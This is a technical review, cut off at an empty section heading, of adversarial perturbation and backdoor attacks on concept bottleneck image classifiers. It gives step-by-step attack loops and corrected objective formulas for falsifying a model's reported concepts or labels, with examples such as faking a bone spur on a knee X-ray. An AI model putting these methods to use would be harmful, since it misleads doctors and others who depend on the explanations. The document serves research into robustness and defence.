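# Adversarial and backdoor attacks on concept bottleneck models

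## What a concept bottleneck model is and what an attacker can reach

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts a fixed list of human-readable attributes of the input, called concepts, and then predicts a label from those concepts alone. A CBM for bird photographs might predict whether the bird has a curved beak and a striped wing, then use those predictions to identify the species. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) named the design and described how to turn an ordinary neural network into a CBM by resizing one of its layers to hold one number per concept and training that layer to match human annotations.

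The design suits settings where somebody has to check the model's predictions. A radiologist looking at a knee X-ray can see that the model found a bone spur, disagree, correct that one entry and watch the predicted severity change. But an attacker can falsify the reasons that the user reads as well as the final label, which is the only target in an ordinary classifier.

### The two parts and how developers train them

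The concept predictor, g, maps an input x to one value per concept. The label head, f, maps those values to a label, so the model's prediction is f(g(x)). Each training example has an input x, a label y and a list of annotated concepts c. The concept loss measures how far g(x) is from c, summed over the concepts, and the label loss measures how far f(g(x)) is from y.

Few datasets come with concept annotations. Three matter most here:

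- Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 312 yes/no attributes, which Koh and colleagues cut to 112.
- Animals with Attributes (AwA), in its second version, has 37,322 animal photographs and 85 attributes.
- The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) set, as Koh and colleagues prepared it, has 36,369 knee X-rays with a severity grade and ten graded clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing.

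In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020 and found CUB in 72, AwA in 22 and OAI in six. They argue that the annotations in CUB (birds) and AwA (animals) are noisy and incomplete, and that correcting a concept on these images has no clear practical importance. Attack papers rely on the same images, so most of their results come from a setting where a false explanation would harm nobody.

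Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the two parts. Joint training fits f and g together by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is positive. As λ approaches zero, the middle layer no longer has to match the concepts, and the model becomes an ordinary network. Sequential training fits g to the concept annotations, freezes it, and then trains f on g's outputs. Independent training trains f on the true annotations, so f is not exposed to g's mistakes until the model is in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) treats this mismatch as a drawback.

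On CUB, the joint model mislabelled 19.9% of the test photographs, the independent model 24.0%, the sequential model 24.3% and an ordinary network 17.5%. The joint model comes closest to the ordinary network because joint training can adjust the concept values to help predict the label. These adjustments do not show up in concept accuracy, where the joint model got 3.1% of its concepts wrong and the other two got 3.4% wrong.

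### Soft concepts, hard concepts and leakage

For each concept, g computes a score called a logit, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function squeezes that score into a value between 0 and 1. A model with soft concepts passes the continuous values on to f. A model with hard concepts passes on only the yes or no that results from thresholding, usually at 0.5. In both cases the user typically reads a yes/no list, the reported concepts. (Some authors use "hard" more narrowly, for models with independent training as well as yes/no values. Here it refers to the values only.)

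The sequential and joint models that Koh and colleagues built for CUB give f the raw logits. Logits of 2 and 8 correspond to probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.9997, so the user's list shows "yes" for both. But f multiplies both logits by the same weight, so the second contributes four times as much as the first. Developers have a reason to keep the logits, because feeding probabilities to the joint model instead raised its label error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

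Leakage is information about the label y that the concept values carry beyond what the named concepts mean. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it using mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If ĉ is the predicted value of a concept and c its true value, the concept leaks when I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y). They also define a second form, in which one concept's value carries extra information about another concept.

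*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) compared single-concept models with an oracle, a label head that received the concept's true value. The joint model made far fewer errors than the oracle, which is only possible if its concept value carried information beyond the concept itself. The sequential and independent models did about as well as the oracle.

Sequential training, the cure that result suggests, does not always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a sequential model to tell odd from even using just two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so the label head should do no better than chance, but it reached 69% accuracy. The predicted probability that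 a seven is a four depends on where that seven lies relative to the network's boundary around fours, and this position contains some information about which digit it is.

Thresholding removes most of this leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), switching from soft to hard values on artificial data with uninformative concepts reduced accuracy to around 0.5, the expected level. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious because they found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about simple data. Sinha and Zhang (2025) misreport this work in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, writing that it found hard concepts leak more than soft ones. Mahinpei and colleagues attribute the problem to soft values.

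Leaky models are unlikely to disappear. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept lists nearly always omit something the label depends on, so a model without leakage has to give up accuracy. Some designs deliberately add a bypass, a channel that carries input features to the label head without going through the concepts. His argument is about usefulness, not security, but an attacker can use any information that reaches the label head without appearing in the reported concepts as an unseen route.

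### A toy model

The running example is a small model with two classes, A and B, and four concepts. Its label head multiplies each concept value by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 1.2. The model predicts class A if this score is positive and class B if it is negative.

| Concept | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved beak | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 | yes |
| Striped wing | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | yes |
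| White belly | −1.5 | 0.3 | −0.45 | no |
| Long tail | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | yes |

The four products add up to 2.35, which leaves a score of 1.15, so the model predicts A. With hard concepts, the values become 1, 1, 0 and 1, the score is 2.3, and the model again predicts A.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes to alter the model's output. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any single pixel, which is a limit on the perturbation's L-infinity norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, the attacker may change every pixel at once, each by up to 3% of the range.

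The usual method for finding such a change is projected gradient descent. The attacker defines a loss that grows as the attack gets closer to its aim, then computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss. The attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount in that direction, moves any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and repeats. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) uses the same signed step to increase the concept loss, producing training images for a defence.

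A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026) backdoor CBMs using a concept trigger, which is a set of fixed values for chosen concepts. A backdoor attack's injection rate is the fraction of training examples that the attacker alters. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target class when the trigger is present.

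Papers on perturbed inputs also report "success rates", but the term means something different there. When Sinha and colleagues try to delete concepts from a prediction, their success rate is the percentage of targeted concepts that flipped. Success rates from the two kinds of paper therefore can't be compared.

### Who could have what access

The most familiar attack is to change the input. The person who uploads the image can do this, and so can anyone able to alter the file between the camera or scanner and the model. To use projected gradient descent, an attacker normally also needs a copy of the model's weights to compute the gradient. An insider has a copy, and anyone can get one if the developer has published the model. An attacker who can only submit images would have to estimate the gradient from many queries or develop the attack on a substitute model, in which case it might not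 work on the real one.

Lai and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reach the training annotations through crowdsourced labelling or through public checklists and taxonomies. CUB was crowdsourced, and a single worker without birding expertise supplied each attribute annotation. Even so, someone who assembles, edits or redistributes the finished dataset is a more plausible attacker than a lone crowdworker. Koh and colleagues settle each attribute by majority vote within a species, and CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so a few false answers would usually lose the vote. The attack that Lai and colleagues describe also changes the class label of every example it alters, which a person hired to tick attributes could not normally do. Medical data have a different weakness, because a single reader assessed each of the OAI concepts except joint narrowing.

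Developers rarely train the concept predictor from scratch. Koh and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and Lai and colleagues also used a pretrained network. Other developers use a large general-purpose model instead of human annotators to produce the concept labels, so whoever controls that model also controls the labels. The plausible attacker here publishes the pretrained weights or can replace the file where developers download it. This is a guess based on how developers work, not on any recorded incident.

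CBMs are designed to let users write values directly into the concept layer, which Koh and colleagues call intervention. The radiologist does this when she corrects the model's value for bone spur. In the toy model, a user who changes curved beak from 0.9 to 0 lowers the score from 1.15 to −0.65, which changes the label from A to B. A dishonest employee with a login could do the same, as could an intruder who controls the software between g and f. Such an attacker has little need for a backdoor, because they can already choose the label without changing the weights.

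Lai and colleagues accept that a real attacker cannot write concept values at test time, but their main experiments insert the trigger that way. Those experiments measure how the label head responds to a trigger that is already in place. An attacker who can supply only a photograph must also get g to produce the trigger. Sinha and Zhang divide attacks into those on the input space and those on the concept space, which groups poisoned annotations with edited concept values. It is better to separate the two, because someone who can tamper with a dataset before training may have no access to the running system.

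### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want to falsify the explanation without changing the label. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a knee X-ray whose severity grade stays the same while the value for bone spurs on the outer side of the femur jumps, which could lead a doctor to prescribe expensive drugs or even surgery for a problem that does not exist. Their attacks remove concepts, add them, or do both. An attacker may instead want only a false label, as in attacks on ordinary classifiers, and not care how the concepts look. The most ambitious aim is a false label with an innocent-looking explanation. In the toy model, the prediction would become B while the concept list stayed at the original yes, yes, no, yes, or changed to another list that a person glancing at the bird would accept.

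Each kind of access could in principle serve each aim:

| Access | False explanation | False label | False label, innocent-looking explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the input | Move concept values across 0.5 and hold the label | Move the score across zero | Move the score across zero while every value stays on its side of 0.5 |
| Changing the training annotations | Teach g a wrong meaning for a concept | Tie a trigger to the target class | Build the trigger from concepts that readers rarely question |
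| Supplying a pretrained part | Supply features that distort a concept on chosen inputs | Supply features with a backdoor in them | Supply a backdoor that shifts values without crossing 0.5 |
| Writing concept values | Overwrite concepts that carry little weight | Overwrite a concept that carries much weight | Shift several values without crossing 0.5 |

Three of the attacks in the last column shift concept values without crossing 0.5, so they work only if f receives more detail than the reported list contains. If the model uses hard concepts and has no bypass, and the label head has not been tampered with, the same list always gives the same label. To change the label, the attacker then has to change at least one entry that the user can read.

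## Changing the reported concepts while the prediction stays the same

An attacker who wants only a false explanation has to push a concept value across 0.5 without changing the label. In the toy model, suppose a perturbed photograph lowers striped wing from 0.6 to 0.4. The concept has a weight of 1, so the score falls from 1.15 to 0.95 and the model still predicts A. But the user now reads yes, no, no, yes and concludes that the model detected no striped wing. Hard concepts don't prevent this, because values of 1, 0, 0 and 1 give a score of 1.3, which also leads to A.

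How much the attacker can change a concept's value depends on its weight. The label stays the same as long as the weighted changes lower the score by less than 1.15. Curved beak has a weight of 2, so its value can fall from 0.9 to just above 0.325. At any value between 0.325 and 0.5, the list shows "no" for curved beak, the concept that contributes most to the prediction, but the prediction does not change.

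In a 2023 AAAI paper, Sinha and colleagues describe three attacks of this kind. Erasure removes a concept that the model reports as present, introduction adds concepts that it reports as absent, and confounding does both at once. If the attacker lowers striped wing to 0.4 and also raises white belly from 0.3 to 0.6, the toy score drops to 0.5, the label is still A, and the list becomes yes, no, yes, yes. Hard concepts would have helped here, because that list gives a score of −0.2 and the label B.

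An attack can be more harmful when the label stays the same. In Sinha and colleagues' example of a knee X-ray with a false bone spur, a hospital that audits the model by comparing its grades with a radiologist's would find nothing wrong, but a doctor could still treat the spur. Erasure could instead hide a real spur. The example is only an illustration, as Sinha and colleagues report no test in which doctors read the altered X-rays.

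### The objective and the loop

Let R be the set of concepts that the attacker wants to remove and N the set that the attacker wants to add. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that maximises the number of successful changes:

(number of concepts in R with g(x + δ) below 0.5) + (number of concepts in N with g(x + δ) at or above 0.5)

The perturbation δ may not change any pixel by more than ε, every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, and f(g(x + δ)) must give the same label as f(g(x)). The objective for erasure counts only the concepts removed, and the objective for introduction counts only the concepts added.

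Gradient methods cannot maximise a count directly. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the count as it was, so the gradient is zero. Sinha and colleagues therefore replace the counts with the concept values themselves, and replace the label constraint with a reward for keeping the original label's score high. If s is that score and x′ is the current image, the loss that the attacker increases is

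L = α · s(x′) + β · (sum of values in N) − γ · (sum of values in R)

The weights α, β and γ set how much each aim counts. For introduction, α is 1, β is 5 and γ is 0. For confounding on the bird and digit images, β is 10 and γ is 5. Erasure targets a single concept. The attacker subtracts that concept's value with a weight of 1, and α is also 1. The knee model outputs a numerical grade instead of a class, so for that model s is the negative of the distance between the new grade and the original one.

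The attack then runs as a loop:

1. Run the model on the original image and record its label and its reported concepts.
2. Compute L for the current image, and the gradient of L with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by 0.0001 in the direction that increases L, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Stop if any pixel has moved by ε, if the label has changed, or if the steps have run out (1,000 for erasure, 5,000 for the other two). An erasure attack also stops, and counts as a success, once its target falls below 0.5.
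5. Otherwise go back to step 2.

This method is cruder than projected gradient descent because the loop ends when the first pixel reaches the limit, even if others could still change further. The loop for introduction and confounding also stops when the label changes but does not restore the previous image, so those runs leave an image with the wrong label. Sinha and colleagues do not report how many final images kept the original label or, for the knee model, how far the grade could drift before it counted as changed.

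The formulas above are corrected versions. The printed ones contain several slips, and anyone who implements them literally will get a different attack:

- For erasure and confounding, the printed loss adds the values of the concepts to be removed. It has to subtract them, or the attack will strengthen those concepts.
- The description of confounding in the appendix swaps the two groups, with relevant concepts going up and irrelevant ones going down.
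- One formula puts a minus sign in front of the label score, which would reward losing the label. The pseudocode has the correct plus sign.
- The erasure pseudocode selects the target concept using the index of the class label.
- In the confounding objective, the second sum runs over the concepts already present instead of the absent ones.
- The label constraint applies f to the image directly and leaves out g.

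Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) restate the three objectives in *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* and correct the last two slips. Sinha and colleagues probably used correct code in their experiments, because their attack erased the target concept in most cases, which a loss that raised the concept could hardly have done. They also print the formula for the Jaccard index upside down. The index measures the overlap between two concept lists as the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on either. The printed formula would give values of at least 1, but every value they report is below 1.

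### Results on undefended models

Sinha and colleagues attacked models trained on CUB (birds), OAI (knees) and ConceptMNIST, a set they built from images of handwritten digits. Ten of ConceptMNIST's twelve concepts identify the digit (such as "is a six"), and the other two record whether the digit's printed form has curved or straight lines. They trained joint models, sequential models and a hybrid, in which the concept predictor learns alone for the first half of training and both parts then learn together.

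For each dataset they drew 500 random test images and averaged the results over three random seeds. They skipped every image that the model mislabelled, which makes sense because the attack is meant to preserve a correct label. They also skipped images on which the model got 60% or fewer of the concepts right or, for the knee X-rays, had a root-mean-square concept error of 0.6 or more. The knee cut-off is more of a problem because the undefended knee models have an overall concept error of 0.56 to 0.58, so a limit of 0.6 may well have removed a large share of the X-rays. The paper gives no count of those that remained.

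The erasure results are percentages of targeted concepts:

| Dataset | Joint | Sequential | Hybrid | Joint, ordinary label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptMNIST | 67 ± 5 | 44 ± 4 | 51 ± 4 | 4 |
| CUB | 66 ± 7 | 56 ± 4 | 59 ± 6 | 1 |
| OAI | 62 ± 3 | 54 ± 5 | 54 ± 4 | 0 |

The attack targets each present concept separately, making a new perturbed image each time. The 66% for birds therefore means that an attacker who picks one present concept can remove it about two times in three, not that two thirds of the concepts disappear at once. The knee concepts are continuous rather than present or absent, so Sinha and colleagues count a success when the value moves by more than 2 in either direction. They chose 2 because they believe a shift of that size could change a diagnosis.

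The last column comes from the same procedure with the concept terms switched off. Only 1% of the concepts disappeared, which suggests that a chosen concept seldom disappears by accident. But an ordinary attack on the label can clearly disturb the explanation too. In the introduction experiment, the same label attack removed 23% of the original bird concepts. The longer run may explain part of the difference.

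For introduction, Sinha and colleagues report the number of new concepts as a percentage of the number originally on the list, along with the percentage of original concepts that survive:

| Model | ConceptMNIST: introduced | ConceptMNIST: retained | CUB: introduced | CUB: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 114 ± 4 | 96 ± 2 | 33 ± 5 | 92 ± 3 |
| Sequential | 71 ± 2 | 93 ± 5 | 30 ± 4 | 97 ± 2 |
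| Hybrid | 102 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 | 31 ± 3 | 95 ± 2 |
| Joint, ordinary label attack | 53 ± 2 | 86 ± 2 | 8 ± 2 | 77 ± 4 |

The 114% increase on ConceptMNIST amounts to only about two or three false concepts per digit, because each digit has two or three true ones. On the bird photographs, the attack lengthened the list of concepts by about a third. It was not run on the knee data, where every concept always has some value.

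For confounding, a lower Jaccard index means a more successful attack on the digits and birds. For the knees, a larger change in the concept values does:

| Measure | Joint | Sequential | Hybrid | Joint, ordinary label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptMNIST: Jaccard | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| CUB: Jaccard | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| OAI: average change | 0.57 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
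| OAI: smallest change | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The index of 0.20 for birds, the most striking result in the paper, means that only a fifth of the concepts on either list appear on both. A separate breakdown for the joint model shows that 31% of the original concepts survived and that the attack added new ones equal to 13% of the original number. Confounding on birds therefore mostly deletes concepts, and it adds far fewer than introduction alone. The two averages in the breakdown would give an index of about 0.27 rather than 0.20, though averaging over images could account for some of the gap.

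Confounding is much weaker on the knee data. It changes concept values by 0.57 on average, well below the shift of 2 that counts as a success for erasure. With that average, at most 29% of the values can have moved by 2 or more.

The digit results should carry the least weight because ten of the concepts restate the label, which a real concept list would rarely do. Even so, an attacker can remove "is a six" while the model still predicts six, probably because the label head receives soft values. If "is a six" falls to 0.45 and the other nine digits stay near zero, the label head can still identify the six, but the list shown to the user no longer contains any digit. An attacker could exploit this in any soft model.

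### Whether joint training is the weak point

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack. They argue that a jointly trained concept predictor is more likely to pick up spurious correlations with the label, which an attacker can exploit.

The paper's results clearly support the conclusion only for ConceptMNIST. On that dataset, the joint model is much more vulnerable to erasure (67% against 44%) and introduction (114% against 71%), with the hybrid in between. All three models get 3% of the concepts wrong, so differences in concept accuracy cannot explain the gap. This is decent evidence that letting the label loss adjust the concept predictor makes the reported concepts less stable, at least on a simple dataset.

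The bird results are less convincing. The joint model's erasure rate of 66 ± 7 overlaps with the sequential model's 56 ± 4, and three seeds are too few to settle a difference of that size. The introduction rates, 33% and 30%, barely differ. Even before the attack, the joint model got 13% of its concepts wrong and the sequential model 7%, whereas Koh and colleagues had reported 3.1% and 3.4% respectively for theirs. Sinha and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.001 in joint training on birds, and such weakly trained concept values may be closer to 0.5, where a smaller perturbation can flip them. The paper does not compare joint and sequential models with equal concept accuracy on birds, which would be a fair test.

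On the knee data, erasure works slightly better on the joint model (62% against 54%), but confounding moves the sequential model's concepts nearly twice as far (1.06 on average against 0.57). Sinha and colleagues cite all three sets of results as evidence that joint models are more vulnerable, and they do not discuss the contrary confounding result on the knee data.

The explanation also has a gap. If joint training ties the concept values closely to the label, moving those values should tend to move the label too, which the attacker has to prevent. A close tie could therefore make a label-preserving attack harder, which might be what happened when the attacker tried to move all ten knee concepts at once. Leakage could make the attack easier, because if the label head uses fine detail in the soft values, an attacker may be able to move a value across 0.5 while keeping enough of that detail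 to preserve the label.

Attacking the concepts of both models without any requirement on the label would help to separate these effects. If the joint model is still easier to attack, the weakness is in its concept predictor. If the gap disappears, the difference came from how the label head uses the concept values. Sinha and colleagues do not report this experiment, and they do not measure leakage or spurious correlation in the models they attacked. Their evidence does not yet justify choosing sequential training for security reasons.

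### How large the perturbations were

The budget for the bird photographs is 0.2 on the algorithm's 0-to-1 pixel scale, which lets every pixel change by up to 51 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Sinha and colleagues say they followed popular benchmarks and link to two public challenges, one on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs. The photograph challenge allows a change of 8 levels, or about 0.03, so the bird budget is more than six times as large. The digit challenge allows 0.3, but its images are almost entirely black and white, and a network can ignore a lot of noise in such images. Sinha and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible without testing whether people notice them, and they accept that the changes start to become visible at larger budgets.

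The budgets for the other two datasets are 30 for ConceptMNIST and 10 for OAI. Neither is possible if pixels run from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, they correspond to about 0.12 and 0.04, which would make the knee attack much smaller than the bird attack. But Sinha and colleagues say the bird budget is relatively low because bird photographs have so many dimensions, and on this reading it is the highest of the three. The bird budget of 0.2 can hardly be on the 0-to-255 scale as well, because it would be smaller than one brightness level and an ordinary image file could not store the change.

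The step size causes a more serious problem. A pixel that moves by 0.0001 at each step can travel at most 0.1 in 1,000 steps. With those settings an erasure attack never reaches even the smallest bird budget, and raising the budget should make no difference. Sinha and colleagues report large differences for the joint models:

| Dataset | Budgets tried | Erasure success |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptMNIST | 10, 30, 50 | 53%, 67%, 70% |
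| CUB | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 65%, 99%, 99% |
| OAI | 10, 15, 20 | 62%, 71%, 74% |

The rise from 65% to 99% on birds can't have come from the stated settings. Either the steps were larger or there were more of them, so readers can't tell from the paper how far the pixels moved. The 5,000 steps for the introduction and confounding attacks allow a movement of 0.5, so the bird figures for those two are possible under the stated settings.

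A larger budget barely strengthens confounding. When the budget for birds rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the share of original concepts that remain falls only from 31% to 28%. The need to keep the label the same is a more likely limit, because once enough concepts are gone, the model starts to predict another species and the loop stops. The size of the perturbation is probably not the limit, since a budget of 0.4 lets an attacker remove almost any single concept.

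Only some of these flaws exaggerate the threat. The perturbation budget for the bird images gives the attacker a lot of room, but the attack loop is weak. It stops when one pixel reaches the limit, and it keeps pushing concepts that have already crossed 0.5 instead of concentrating on those that have not. A better attack might do as well with a smaller perturbation. The results show that undefended models are vulnerable to large perturbations of bird photographs, but not whether they are vulnerable to perturbations of 0.03.

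### Later attempts and related attacks

Li and colleagues came closest to a replication when they used confounding attacks to test a system that repairs faulty concept lists, with ordinary CBMs for comparison. Their datasets include CUB and MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records from which the model predicts a patient's early warning score using 22 concepts about vital signs.

Their main measure is how well the reported concepts obey a set of logical rules, such as two concepts always occurring together or a species never having a certain feature. For birds they built about 15,000 rules from experts' ratings of how strongly each concept goes with each species. The score for an ordinary CBM fell steadily as the perturbation grew:

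| Perturbation magnitude | CUB | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| 4 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| 8 | 77.4 | 75.7 |
| 16 | 53.7 | 50.4 |
| 32 | 39.4 | 39.8 |

Li and colleagues also tested a CBM with an added logic module that constrains only the label, which leaves the concept predictor unprotected. On birds, perturbations of magnitude 32 reduced its concept accuracy from 96.9% to 80.2%, while its label accuracy stayed at about 59%. With 112 concepts, that is roughly 19 more wrong concepts per bird. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues write that an attacked bird typically has one to ten wrong concepts, which fits only the smaller perturbations. The rule score of a model with hard concepts also fell, from 85.6 to 47.6, though this model has a side channel that could have helped keep its label stable.

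These results from a different group support the basic claim that an attack can badly corrupt the reported concepts while label accuracy barely changes. They also suggest that smaller perturbations may be enough. If the magnitudes refer to a 0-to-255 pixel scale, 8 is the standard limit of about 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the damage at that level is already substantial. But Li and colleagues do not state the scale, and they use the same four numbers for hospital records, which have no pixels. Their bird models also reach only about 60% label accuracy, compared with the 76 to 80% that Koh and colleagues obtained. Li and colleagues do not compare joint with sequential training, so their results add nothing to Sinha and colleagues' findings on that question.

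Erasing one concept may also change others. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) tests a related design, in which a probabilistic model replaces the label head, and reports that an attack on one attribute also reduced the accuracy of other attributes. Sinha and colleagues count only whether the target concept disappeared, so some of their successful erasures may have altered other concepts too. An attacker who wants to remove one bone spur from an otherwise normal list of concepts would have to add a loss term that penalizes changes to the other concepts.

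Two papers from 2026 look relevant from their titles but do not test this kind of attack. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calls the concept layer a previously unexplored attack surface and does not cite the work of Sinha and colleagues. His attacks aim to change the label, but he also calculates how far the concept values must move, in straight-line distance, before the label changes. This distance is about 0.46 for an undefended model on 15 bird species and 0.42 for the toy model. An attacker who wants to keep the label can make any shorter move, such as lowering striped wing from 0.6 to 0.4, a distance of 0.2. Longer moves can also keep the label if they run alongside the boundary between the classes.

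Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, cite the attacks of Sinha and colleagues as evidence that a concept bottleneck can reduce robustness. Sinha and colleagues' experiments can't show this, because they compare CBMs only with other CBMs, and an ordinary network has no reported concepts to falsify. In their own tests, Zhang and colleagues randomly changed an image generator's inputs or concepts and checked whether the predicted label changed. They count concept flips in the generator, where a flip is meant to change the picture itself, so the results tell us little about whether an attacker can make a model misreport the concepts in a picture that still looks the same.

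In their 2025 survey, Sinha and Zhang, who both worked on the original attacks, mention the system built by Li and colleagues but no reruns of the original experiments. No stronger attack of this type seems to have appeared since. The obvious next experiment is to attack accurate joint and sequential bird models with a budget of 8 brightness levels and proper projection, counting an attack as successful only if the final image keeps its label. This would be fairly easy to run.

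## Changing the prediction while the reported concepts stay the same

The reverse attack changes the label but leaves the reported concepts unchanged. CBMs are meant to let users check a prediction by comparing its concepts with the image, but under this attack a user can confirm every reported concept and still accept a false label.

In the toy model, the attacker pushes every concept value towards 0.5 and stops just short of it. The original values were 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose a perturbed photograph changes them as follows:

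| Concept | Weight | New value | Weight × value | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved beak | 2.0 | 0.51 | 1.020 | yes |
| Striped wing | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.510 | yes |
| White belly | −1.5 | 0.49 | −0.735 | no |
| Long tail | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.255 | yes |

The products now add up to 1.05, so the score is −0.15 and the label becomes B. The list is still yes, yes, no, yes.

Only a narrow range of concept values changes the label while keeping this list the same. With this list, the score can't fall below −0.2, which it approaches as all four values approach 0.5. To change the label from A, the attacker has to lower curved beak below 0.6 and raise white belly above about 0.37. Even so, keeping the list intact makes the shortest move only slightly longer. The shortest move to the class boundary, the quantity that Sridhar calculates, is 0.42 and would flip two entries on the list, while the shortest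 move that flips none is about 0.43.

A developer with a linear label head can use the same arithmetic as a test, by setting each concept to the least favourable value that its reported entry allows and computing the score. If the label stays the same, no perturbation of any size can change it without changing the list. With a constant of −0.9 instead of −1.2, the toy model would pass, since the score could not fall below 0.1. The test is much less useful for models that pass raw logits to the label head, as Koh and colleagues' bird models do, because a reported "no" then covers every logit below zero, however far below.

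### Steering around the thresholds

Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It is projected gradient descent with an extra step that protects concepts close to their thresholds. The attacker chooses no target class, so any wrong label will do. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the current image. Give up if any reported concept has changed, and stop with a success if the label has changed.
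2. Take the sign of the label loss's gradient at each pixel as the proposed change.
3. Find the sensitive concepts, which are those with a logit between −γ and γ. With γ at 0.1, these are concepts with values between about 0.475 and 0.525.
4. For each sensitive concept, compute the gradient of its logit and mark every pixel whose proposed change would push the concept towards its threshold.
5. Multiply the proposed change at each marked pixel by β, a number between −1 and 0. Give up if every pixel is marked.
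6. Apply the resulting changes, scaled by the step size and kept within ε, and repeat.

If β is 0, the marked pixels do not change in that round. Opsahl and Antun chose −0.1, which changes them by a tenth of a step in the opposite direction.

Suppose the attack on the toy model has lowered curved beak to 0.7 and striped wing to 0.51. Only striped wing is sensitive. A pixel change that would lower both concepts is now slightly reversed, but one that lowers curved beak and raises striped wing is applied in full. Curved beak can therefore keep falling while striped wing stays near 0.51.

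Step 4 of the printed pseudocode mistakenly tests for "not equal" where the accompanying description requires "equal", so a literal implementation would damp the harmless pixels and let the dangerous ones through. The experimental code probably followed the description, because the attack did better than plain projected gradient descent.

### Success rates

Opsahl and Antun attacked ordinary CBMs with soft concepts and no bypass. They used CUB and two versions of ConceptShapes, a set of artificial images that each contain two geometric shapes. The class is the pair of shapes, such as triangle and rectangle, and the concepts describe features such as size, colour and stripes. They attacked every test image that the model had classified correctly, and counted an attack as successful if the predicted label changed but no reported concept did.

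| Dataset | Concept-preserving attack | Plain projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| ConceptShapes, 10 classes, 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| ConceptShapes, 21 classes, 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

These models have no bypass around the concepts, but the attacker could still change the prediction through the soft concept values alone, without changing the reported concepts. On the artificial images, protecting the sensitive concepts raised the success rate by only about four percentage points, because an ordinary label attack often leaves a short list of concepts unchanged by accident. On the bird photographs, where any of 112 concepts might flip, protecting the sensitive ones more than tripled the success rate.

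This algorithm could probably be improved. It stops as soon as a concept flips, and Opsahl and Antun suggest letting it backtrack instead. Their best value of γ on both kinds of image was 0.1, the largest they tried, so a wider protected band might also help.

The perturbations on the bird photographs were small. The stated limit of ε = 1 has no effect, because 300 steps of 0.000075 can move a pixel by at most 0.0225. If those steps are on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, that is about 6 of 256 brightness levels. If they apply after the usual rescaling of the network's inputs, it is little more than one level, and saving the image as an ordinary file might undo part of the attack. Either way, the change is far below the 0.2 that Sinha and colleagues allowed on the same photographs, and below the common limit of 0.03. The ConceptShapes settings allow a pixel to move by 0.8 or more. Opsahl and Antun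 say the altered images look identical to the originals, but they do not report how far the pixels moved.

The weakness of the bird result is that the attack preserved concept predictions that were often poor to begin with. Before any attack, about half of the test photographs had 15 or more of their 112 concepts wrong. Opsahl and Antun call this about as good as random guessing. A coin toss would get 56 wrong, so they presumably mean that most concepts are absent and a model could do as well by nearly always answering "no". The 27 to 36% on ConceptShapes is cleaner evidence because the models learned those concepts properly, although the images are much simpler. The ConceptShapes concepts also leave out the shapes themselves, so training rewards the model for encoding shape information in the soft values.

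Each rate comes from one model per dataset, without repeats. A peer-reviewed version, *Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl, 2026), keeps the attack, and nobody seems to have published a stronger one since. It is plausible to infer that leakier models are easier to attack in this way, but no experiment seems to have measured models' leakage and tested this.

### Bypass connections

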